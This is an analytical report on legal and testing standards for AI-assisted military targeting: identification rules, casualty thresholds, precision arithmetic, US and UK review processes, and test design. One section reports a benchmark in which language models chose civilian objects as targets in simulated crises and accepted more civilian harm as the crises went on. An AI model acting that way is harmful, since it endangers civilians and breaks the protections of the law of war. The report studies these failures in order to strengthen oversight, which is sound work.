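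In planned targeting, positive identification is the last step before the attack, when somebody has to match the file the staff have worked on to a real object, such as a lorry on the road. In dynamic targeting, the crew identifies the target early and then has to track it. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. That rule converts well into a software requirement. If a white van enters an underpass and two white vans come out, the system should withdraw the identification rather than transfer it to whichever van is nearer.

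Positive identification does not establish that an attack is lawful. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who found that a force may formally achieve it from a single intelligence source that does not show the object to be a lawful target. A system can correctly match a building to the one in the file even when the file is wrong about what the building is. Testers therefore need to count cases where the system picks the wrong object separately from cases where it picks the intended object on a mistaken view of its status, because better cameras reduce only the first kind of error.

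Sari treats these operational standards as policy tools for applying the rule of distinction, so they are weak evidence of what the law requires. A force can require two independent sources, or a new observation of the target within the ten minutes before firing, without conceding that the law requires either.

### Collateral damage estimation and casualty thresholds

Collateral damage estimation forecasts the harm an attack will do to civilians and their property. In outline, staff work out how far the proposed weapon's effects will reach from the aim point, identify the buildings within that distance, and estimate how many people will be inside. US forces have used software for much of this, along with a reference table that projects how many civilians are likely to be in an area (Dorsey, 2025, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*).

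The estimate is most useful for comparing options. Suppose a bomb's effects would reach a block of 40 flats, and the table lists an assumed three people per flat at night and one at midday. Waiting until midday would reduce the number of people exposed from 120 to 40. Waiting until midday and using a smaller bomb that reaches only ten of the flats would reduce it to ten.

The figure excludes any harm that the model behind it leaves out, and Dorsey notes that these models often omit secondary explosions and knock-on effects. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), discusses an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. AI can simulate how long the power will be out and which hospitals and water pumps will fail. Harm that planners once considered too uncertain to specify therefore becomes foreseeable, and they have to take it into account. But wartime data often omit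 improvised repairs and the informal routes that aid convoys use, so a strike that cuts one of these routes will appear harmless if the model doesn't include it.

Forces have often combined the estimate with a threshold. The US used the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which triggered a requirement for higher approval, until the Pentagon abandoned it. Dorsey reports that the value was sometimes zero expected civilian deaths and reportedly reached thirty in some operations.

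A threshold of this kind determines who makes the decision. It was not meant to define how much harm is lawful, as Geoffrey Corn explains in work that Dorsey cites. Suppose the limit is ten expected deaths. A commander wants to destroy a lorry carrying rifles, with eight expected deaths, although the lorry will be alone on an open road in an hour. The strike is under the limit but unlawful, because waiting is a feasible precaution. Another strike, with twelve expected deaths, would stop a rocket battery that is firing on a town. That decision must go to a higher headquarters, which may find the strike lawful.

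The threshold also applies to an average, which can be the same for very different risks. Four expected deaths could mean an office where four cleaners work every night, or a hall that is empty on nineteen nights out of twenty and holds 80 people on the other. A commander ought to know which it is, because a phone call or another hour of surveillance could remove nearly all the risk at the hall but none at the office. A limit on each strike also does not cap the total expected deaths in a campaign of several hundred strikes a day.

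People easily read unintended meanings into numbers like these. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, uses the casualty value to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. This lets researchers compare models consistently, but a model that stays below the number has only complied with an old approval policy, and its choices may still be disproportionate.

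Even with a perfect estimate, some cases would be hard to decide. A Just Security commentary discusses what a commander should do when the expected losses are neither clearly excessive nor clearly acceptable. She might attack because the harm is not clearly excessive, or hold back because it might be. A casualty threshold cannot settle that choice, although it can be used to refer the case to someone more senior.

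### How accuracy turns into wrong targets

Five terms help describe how well a system separates lawful targets from everyone else. Sensitivity is the share of lawful targets that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. The base rate is the share of all the people it examines who are lawful targets. Precision is the share of the people it flags who are lawful targets. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches its results. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right.

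Suppose a system examines 10,000 people, of whom 2% are lawful targets, and is right 95% of the time on both groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The system flags 680 people, and 190 of them are lawful targets, so its precision is 28%. It is right about 95% of all the people it examines and wrong about 72% of those it flags. The reason is the size of the two groups: 5% of 9,800 is a much larger number than 95% of 200. The general formula is

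precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

which here gives 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), or 0.28.

A second check of equal quality, with errors independent of the first, would pass 95% of the 190 lawful targets, about 180 people, and 5% of the other 490, about 25 people. Precision would rise to 88% because each independent check multiplies the odds that a person on the list is a lawful target by 19, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The odds are 1 to 49 before any check, 19 to 49 after one, and 361 to 49 after two. The improvement is large, but about 25 people who are not lawful targets would remain on the list, and the second check would also have rejected about ten who are.

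All of this depends on the two checks making errors independently. If the first check flags a man because a militant once owned his phone number, an analyst who looks up that number in the same database will find the same militant. If the second check repeats every error of the first, all 680 people pass and precision stays at 28%. If half of the 490 wrong flags come from faults in data that both checks use, and the second check catches 95% of the rest, about 257 people pass wrongly and precision reaches only 41%.

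Wolf draws a similar distinction between two kinds of check a human operator can make. The operator can use the system's own data to judge whether the result seems right, or can apply a new feature that the system has not used. The reported check on whether Lavender's targets were male was of the second kind, but new information may still be weak. If all the lawful targets in the example were men and half of the wrongly flagged people were women, checking for sex would raise precision from 28% to 44%, so most of the people left on the list would still be wrongly flagged.

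The base rate matters as much as the quality of the system. If 20% of the 10,000 people were lawful targets, the first check alone would flag 1,900 targets and 400 other people, for a precision of 83%. A force can raise the base rate by examining fewer people for better reasons, for instance only those a drone has seen at a firing position rather than everyone in the city who owns a phone. Testing the system on equal numbers of targets and civilians also raises the base rate. A supplier that did this would correctly report a precision of 95% for the test, but that figure would be useless for predicting precision in a population where one person in fifty is a target.

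The vocabulary causes mistakes. Wolf often uses "rate of false positives" for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 72% in the first example, while the statisticians' false positive rate is 5%. The error of about 10% reported for Lavender is also a share of the people it flagged. A contract that asks for "95% accuracy" without naming the measure could allow either result.

In most commercial uses this would not matter much. Defense One (2024) notes that models which extrapolate from patterns do well where a false positive does little harm, as when a company is choosing whom to advertise to. In targeting, a false positive may kill an innocent person. To reach a precision of 95% with one check at a base rate of 2%, the example system would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or ten wrong flags among 9,800 people, which is roughly one-fiftieth of its current rate.

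Calibration needs to be tested separately from accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 US Air Force experiment in which a targeting algorithm reported 90% confidence but was right only 25% of the time. Daniel Simpson, the general who described the result, blamed the training data. Such overconfidence is worse for an operator than low accuracy alone, because the confidence score is often the only sign of which results to distrust.

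A score that is well calibrated in one place may also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose the developers tune the example system on a population where 20% of people are lawful targets, so that it correctly shows 83% beside each flag. In a district where only 2% of people are lawful targets, it will still show 83%, but only 28% of its flags will be right. An operator cannot see this from the screen, so somebody has to estimate the local base rate and correct the score.

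### How much certainty an attack needs

The law does not convert directly into any of these measures. States and courts express the certainty that an attacker needs in words, which Sari collects:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges the planners to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Israel's Supreme Court | Well-based information, with a heavy burden on the attacking army |
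| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| US *Law of War Manual* | An honest and genuine belief, in good faith, that rests on more than speculation |

Norway's standard is the only one with an obvious numerical reading, a probability above 50%. In the example, the first check fails this standard at 28%, and the two independent checks together pass at 88%. But the standard seems harder to accept when software applies it to many people than when a soldier applies it to one person whose status is in doubt. If a force attacked everyone with a 51% chance of being a lawful target, about 49 of every 100 people it attacked would not be lawful targets.

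The Red Cross commentary is at the other extreme, and many lawyers reject it as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Past US policy for counter-terrorism strikes required "near certainty", which commentators usually describe as much stricter than the law. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* disputes this, arguing that away from active war zones, where the policy was meant to apply, the law itself may require something close to near certainty.

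That argument assumes that the standard varies with the circumstances, and so does the main case against any fixed number. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating certainty as a single threshold. They argue that such a threshold neither reflects how forces choose targets nor strikes the right balance between military need and humanity. In a later Lieber Institute commentary, Michael Schmitt writes that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. The attacker must discount the expected value of the attack for doubt about whether the identification is right, whether the weapon will destroy the target, and whether destroying it will have the desired effect. If the probabilities are 60%, 90% and 50%, the attack is worth 27% of its value if all three were certain. The attacker then weighs that discounted value against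 the harm that would follow from a mistake. Schmitt adds that well-trained attackers do most of this by intuition.

Sari agrees that it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold. The sliding scale fits some cases well. Many commanders would attack a vehicle if they were 60% confident that it was a missile launcher about to fire on a city, but few would say they had done enough to verify a target if they had the same confidence that a man asleep at home was an army clerk.

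However, the scale makes a civilian's protection depend on whom the attacker mistakes him for. A farmer who resembles a senior commander gets less protection than one who resembles a sentry, although neither has done anything to lose it. The scale is also hard to audit, since an attacker can nearly always describe the target as valuable.

Another objection to fixed numbers applies to all the measures above. Precision describes a group, whereas the duty to verify concerns the particular person or object under attack. In the Dragomir Milošević appeal, which Sari cites, the Yugoslavia tribunal required a case-by-case assessment and refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the character of the zones where they took place. A precision of 88% provides the same evidence about each of the 205 people on the list. A commander who attacked them all on that basis alone would know in advance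 that about 25 were not lawful targets, and would have done nothing to find out which.

These are good reasons for lawyers not to write a universal percentage into the law, but they do not help an engineer, because software that sorts people or objects into two groups needs a cut-off. Since the commander has to answer for that cut-off, it makes sense to choose a separate figure for each target class and setting, on legal advice, and treat it as the minimum for passing a case to a person. A score above the cut-off would then only start the verification of that target.

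### How much error the law tolerates

Bo finds no agreement among states on how much error is acceptable, and asks whether a weapon becomes indiscriminate by its nature at an error rate of 50% or 70%, a question with no authoritative answer. The ICRC's position paper treats reliability as a legal matter because an unreliable weapon may be indiscriminate, but it gives no figure either. It says the target profile must fit the legal definition, the sensor must detect the right features, the software and trigger must respond properly, and the strike must hit what the system selected. If each of these four conditions is met 98% of the time and the failures are independent, all four are met about 92% of the time. A requirement that covers only software error will therefore understate the total error.

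The rule on indiscriminate weapons sets only an outer limit. The duty to take feasible precautions still applies to systems well within that limit. According to Wolf, the first precaution is to establish how many of a system's flags are wrong. Without that figure, a commander cannot tell whether another hour of checking would spare one person or a hundred. On this view, the tolerable error is whatever remains after every feasible improvement, so it will fall as the technology gets better.

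Some writers object to judging a system by its error rate at all. Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bo quotes, argues that being right 99.9% of the time is not good enough if the military cannot explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. It is fair to ask for an explanation of the failures, because an average can hide a serious fault. If the rare errors all involve ambulances, for example, a separate limit for ambulances could catch the problem. But if the lack of an explanation were reason enough to reject a system, it would also rule out soldiers, since no army can explain their mistakes in this way.

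The most common defence of an imperfect system is that people are imperfect too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, argues that human targeting suffers from fear, anger, excessive trust and a tendency to cling to first impressions. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets because machines do not share those limits. This seems to imply that a system as accurate as a person is good enough, and that rejecting it would lead to more civilian deaths.

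Bo replies that hardly anyone has measured how often people choose the wrong target. There are no good statistics, and armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret. The available evidence suggests that official records are a poor guide. Just Security reports that investigators who examined coalition strikes on Islamic State in Iraq found that one in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The one-in-five figure is not a rate of misidentification, because some of those who died were near a legitimate target, but many deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

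A gap of that size makes the comparison unreliable in both directions. If a force takes its human baseline from official records, it may reject a machine that is in fact safer than its own staff. If it then counts the machine's errors through the same reporting system, it will miss most of them, and the machine will look far better than it is. A fair comparison would test the software, experienced analysts, and the two working together on the same set of cases with known answers. The combined test is the most important because, as Bo points out, armed forces mostly intend to combine people with machines, and the errors of one feed into the other.

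Even with good data, matching human accuracy would not be enough. If software allows a headquarters to attack ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it will attack ten times as many wrong ones. The duty to take feasible precautions also depends on what the attacker could have done on this occasion, so a commander who could easily have halved the errors cannot meet it by showing that an unaided analyst would have made just as many. Human performance is a useful minimum, and a system that falls below it needs a very strong justification, but reaching it does not by itself satisfy the rest of the law.

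### A specimen requirement

A usable requirement has to fix the target class, the environment, the maximum error, the confidence with which testers must show it, and what the system does when it is uncertain. The following illustration is for a decision-support system that looks for vehicles:

> The system recommends only self-propelled air-defence radars of three named models. It operates only by day, over open country at least two kilometres from any settlement, on imagery less than 30 minutes old, and where intelligence indicates that at least 2% of the vehicles present are such radars. It must flag at least 90% of those radars and no more than one in 6,000 other vehicles. The second limit applies separately to lorries, mobile cranes and ambulances. Testers must show with 95% confidence that the system meets each figure, using vehicles and places that the developers did not use in training.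 If the score is below the approved cut-off, two sensors disagree, or any condition above does not hold, the system must mark the object "undetermined", make no recommendation and refer the imagery to an analyst.

If 200 of 10,000 vehicles were radars, a system that just met these limits would flag 180 of the radars and one or two other vehicles, for a precision of about 99%. If only 20 were radars, precision would fall to about 92%, which is why the requirement includes a minimum base rate. The confidence level means that a system whose true error rate exceeded a limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. No treaty sets these figures, so the commander who approves them has to be able to defend them. "Undetermined" must also remain an acceptable result in use. If headquarters counts such results as failures and presses the developers to reduce them, the quickest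 way to comply is to lower the cut-off.

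## Testing, legal review and approval before use

Once a military has written requirements for a weapon or targeting tool, it has to check whether the system meets them, and someone needs the authority to reject it if it does not. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, has some of the most detailed public rules for this. It requires testing, a legal review and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials at two points.

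### What designers and testers must do

The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's state and switch its functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

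Section 3 of the directive covers testing. Verification checks that the hardware and software match their specification, and validation checks that the system does the job it is needed for. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still changing the design, and operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that staff can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase.

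The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version of the directive aimed to "ensure" that systems were robust, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the new phrase is weaker. The new phrase is also more accurate, because no amount of testing can ensure that a machine will never fail. But the directive does not specify a confidence level, so testers can call almost any result sufficient.

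The directive defines acceptable failure in words but gives no figure for it. Minimising failure means reducing how often unintended engagements happen and how much harm they do "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department of Defense distinguishes this from reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon can therefore pass even if testers expect it to hit the wrong target occasionally, as any weapon might. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

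The term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It does not clearly cover a deliberate strike on a building that the target file wrongly describes, so a test programme that counts only unintended engagements could record such a strike as a success.

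### What senior officials verify

Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
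| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist, to a standard that reflects the harm an error could do | Testers have assessed reliability in realistic conditions and shown that staff can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
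| Monitoring | No separate check | A system is in place to notice changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The first review happens while the design is still cheap to change, and most of the evidence is available by the second. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The officials decide what counts as substantial.

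### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the target
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attack is very fast or very large
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects
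- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

All four still need testing and a legal review. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people.

The first exemption covers a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which the Pentagon intends it to work autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that some weapons are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius drone from the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly run a whole mission on its own, although its operator makes the final decision to attack. A change of orders is enough to make such a weapon autonomous. Under the directive, combatant commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon autonomously or to modify it to work that way. This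 rule also matters for testing, because trials in which an operator chose every target are weak evidence of how the weapon chooses targets by itself.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. Under a waiver, the armed service must still test the weapon and review its legality, but no senior official has to confirm that it has.

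It is unclear how often anyone has used this process. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. It also cites a Congressional Research Service report, updated in November 2022, in which researchers said they knew of none and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. After the 2023 revision, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been through the process.

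### The overdue revision and the new command

Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the 2023 text "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials decide which weapons need review.

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year. As of early December, the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

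Congress may also legislate. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, set testing criteria, require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be especially useful because near misses reveal faults before they cause deaths. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

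On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and that the Pentagon wants it established by 1 October 2027, with legislation from Congress. Each armed service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Vincent obtained a 30 November memo that set a 31 December deadline for consulting Congress on those authorities (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If no legislation comes, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

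None of these announcements altered the rules on testing or approval. The directive applies to every organisation in the department, so it will cover the new command. It is less clear who would be responsible for the command's weapons. The directive assigns design, testing and legal review to the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, and a new command that buys its own weapons would need to be added to that list. Hegseth also wants procurement and operations to merge so that troops and engineers can "rapidly iterate". If they do, the people who want a change fielded quickly may also decide whether it needs another test.

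### Software that recommends targets

A tool that nominates targets can go without the senior review for two reasons. If it runs on a headquarters computer, it appears to fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. If officials treated it as part of a weapon system, the whole system would qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption because an operator would still select the target.

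| System | Testing under Section 3 | Legal review under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless exempt or waived |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision-support software outside a weapon system | No | No | No |

The justification for this is that a person approves the recommendation before the attack. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not guarantee control when software leaves little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An assurance process that relies on the person should therefore test whether the person catches the software's mistakes.

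Other policies do apply, but they impose only general duties. The White House memorandum requires all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It ordered officials to submit standard methods for doing so within 120 days, by 3 October. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which should place it under the ordinary rules for buying and testing equipment. None of these policies requires three named officials to confirm, before anyone uses a tool, that commanders can exercise proper judgement with it.

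*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close part of the gap. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials take "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or the munition, and that the term should also cover software that selects targets and directs the force. They say the directive should cover any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. However, their proposed definition requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read strictly, it would exclude a tool that ranks 500 targets for an officer who approves each one. A rule for decision support would have to depend on what the software contributes to the choice of target, regardless of who gives the final approval.

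### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the Protocol's parties to conduct a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Protocol defines neither "means" nor "method", so lawyers can disagree about whether the article covers decision-support software. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy.

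On a narrow reading, "means" covers only weapons and the equipment that delivers force with them, which excludes a ranking program. On a wider reading, a "method" is a way of conducting hostilities. A force that draws up its target list by scoring a whole population is fighting differently from one whose analysts build each case by hand, even if both drop the same bombs. The main objection to the wider reading is that it has no obvious limit, since maps, radios and spreadsheets also influence attacks. A workable limit would be to review software that identifies particular people or objects for attack, because a fault in it can directly change whom the force kills. This fits the purpose of the article better than a test based on whether the software is inside a missile.

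A legal review would rarely end in a ban, because almost any ranking tool has some lawful use. Most of the review's value would lie in the conditions the lawyers attach. They might approve a system for targeting air-defence radars but not people, or only for use with imagery less than 30 minutes old. These conditions can protect people only if they are passed on to the unit that uses the tool and, preferably, built into the software.

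A second legal basis for requiring testing does not depend on how the software is classified. An article on the Minab school strike in the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that if a force builds decision support into its targeting, the duty to verify targets must include precautions that ensure the system's accuracy and reliability. This is persuasive, since a check by an unreliable system verifies very little. The duty to verify is probably customary law, so it would also bind states outside the Protocol. The practical weakness is that the duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a planner with an hour to spare cannot run thousands of trials. Someone else must have run them earlier and passed on the results.

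### Britain's broader policy

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry also has a general AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. The policy covers AI across defence, so it applies to a program that recommends targets even if nobody considers the program a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for compliance. Project teams must assess the ethical risks and refer the most serious cases upwards, sometimes to ministers.

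The British policy, JSP 936, has the better scope because it ties the level of scrutiny to risk, whereas under the US directive scrutiny depends first on the type of system. Under JSP 936, a tool that scores people for attack should therefore get more scrutiny than one that schedules lorry repairs. The US directive is more exact about what must be true before a weapon goes into service and which officials must verify it, so it is easier to tell whether they have done their job. JSP 936 depends more on the team's own risk assessment, and a team that wants its project to succeed has a reason to underrate the risk. Neither policy sets a maximum error rate.

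### What a clean test record proves

Machine-learning systems produce statistical inferences, so some error is unavoidable, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out. Testing can only put a limit on how often errors happen. Suppose the requirement is an error rate below one in 1,000. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of passing a single trial is 0.999, and the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim 95% confidence, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

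0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. A useful approximation is that after *n* clean trials, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. If failures occur, the claim needs more trials:

| Claimed error rate, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
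| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose a column before the trial starts. If they extend the trial whenever a failure occurs, until the system passes, their real confidence is below 95%. The first column, which allows no errors, may not be the best choice, because a system with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

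These numbers are far beyond what live firing can supply. Twenty successful shots rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. Recognition software is easier to test because testers can run it on stored images. But the specimen requirement in the previous section allowed only one wrong flag in 6,000 other vehicles, and applied that limit separately to lorries, mobile cranes and ambulances. To show at the same confidence that the software meets the limit, testers would need about 18,000 examples of each with no errors. Few armies have pictures of 18,000 ambulances under field conditions. An army without them could accept a weaker claim for ambulances, or add a separate safeguard, such as a block on any vehicle that might be one.

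The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a supplier reports no errors in 3,000 frames of video, but the frames show only 30 lorries, 100 frames each. If the software reacts to each lorry in the same way in every frame, the supplier has effectively run 30 trials. That supports a claim of an error rate below about 10%, whereas 3,000 independent trials would support a claim of below about 0.1%. Simulation has a similar problem. A computer can generate a million scenes overnight, but the result applies to the simulated world, and errors in how the simulator draws smoke or shadows will recur in every scene.

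### Another place, season or enemy

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the force will use the system. If they are not, more trials of the same kind will not correct the estimate. Suppose a system tested only in summer has an error rate of one in 1,000 in those trials but one in 20 in snow. If a tenth of its use is in snow, its overall error rate is about one in 170.

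An overconfident targeting algorithm failed in a 2021 US Air Force experiment because its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from one that looked down almost vertically.

Human activity changes as well. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, from April 2026, describes two strikes on civilian cars after people had loaded water containers into them. The US strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Israeli missile near the Lebanese border in November 2023 killed a woman and her three granddaughters. The article suggests that software trained on footage of past car-bomb attacks may have flagged the loading of the cars, but says it is impossible to know how either target was selected. Although the cases therefore do not prove a software failure, they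 show that tests should include civilians loading water containers into cars, because families carry water in most war zones and a model that learned to associate containers with explosives in one war could make the same association in the next.

The article proposes that combatant commanders confirm, before deployment, that each targeting system has been validated for the local humanitarian organisations and civilian conditions. This is sensible and requires fairly little testing. Three hundred local cases without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100. A test of that size would not satisfy a strict requirement, but it could expose a system that performs much worse in the new location.

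Enemy behaviour is harder to sample in tests than weather, because opponents look for cases that the software gets wrong and then produce more of them, perhaps by building decoys or parking launchers beside lorries of the same shape. The average error rate in a fixed set of trials therefore puts no upper limit on the error rate against such an opponent. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. In practice, this means paying a separate team to try to defeat the system and treating each success as a fault to fix, because the team's successes cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

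### Why each update reopens the question

Statistically, a retrained model is a new system. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change to the map display does not affect vehicle identification. Retraining a neural network adjusts many of its internal values at once, so an update that improves its recognition of tanks can worsen its recognition of tractors. The 3,000 clean trials tested only the old version. If a supplier issues an update every week, repeating the trials for each one would take 156,000 trials a year.

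Reusing the same 3,000 images saves effort but weakens the evidence, because developers who see the failures will fix the system's errors on those particular images. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck, even if each test uses new images. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each new test and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

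After initial operational testing, the directive requires developers to check that changes have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. New operating states need additional tests, but a complete retest is not required. Senior officials become involved again only if the change is substantial. None of these rules apply to a headquarters tool outside the directive. The White House memorandum does require that no company be able to materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which gives the government a chance to insist on a test. It also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

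Testers can reduce the burden by running the new version silently beside the old one. If the two give the same answer in all of 3,000 fresh, representative cases, they probably disagree in fewer than one case in 1,000. The new version's error rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement, so if testers had already shown the old rate to be below one in 1,000, the new one is probably below two in 1,000. Testers don't have to establish the right answer in each case, which is usually the expensive part. A force can also keep a tested version in service for several months and accept that it is not the newest.

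### Tests of models on military tasks

Public tests of current models on these tasks are scarce. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, report that the tests that determine whether a language model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They also argue that ordinary benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions, reveal little about how it behaves in a headquarters where people must deal with thousands of outputs under pressure. They want states to test the model, data, screen, operators and chain of command together, at their real working speed.

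The 2025 benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* placed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. All three models chose civilian objects as targets. Llama selected an average of 3.47 such targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, a change that a single-question test would have missed. The average simulated casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones.

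One model chose nearly four times as many civilian targets as another on the same kind of task, which is a strong reason to repeat the tests when a headquarters replaces its model, as Maven's users did in 2026. These figures are not estimates of Maven's error rate, because the models acted without human reviewers and all three are now old.

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. The Pentagon reported that this cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. The time saved could protect civilians if staff use it to check more buildings. But the figure measures only speed, and a tool that approved every record without reading it would be even faster. A useful trial would measure accuracy by planting known errors in the data and counting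 how many the staff found with and without the assistant.

### Tests for protected emblems

The law gives special protection to medical staff, vehicles and buildings that display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that either these emblems and the logos of aid organisations appear to be missing from the data used to train military models, or the models treat them as background. Testers therefore do not check for them. Aid workers may also look like troops to a detection system, because they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and radios, and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise them.

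Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. This would make a good early requirement because emblems are visible and testers can agree on the right answer. The test would have to include emblems that are dirty, partly hidden or seen at a steep angle, since a clean red cross on a white roof is easy to recognize. Even if an enemy may be misusing the emblem, the software only has to withhold its recommendation and refer the case to a person, who can examine the evidence of misuse.

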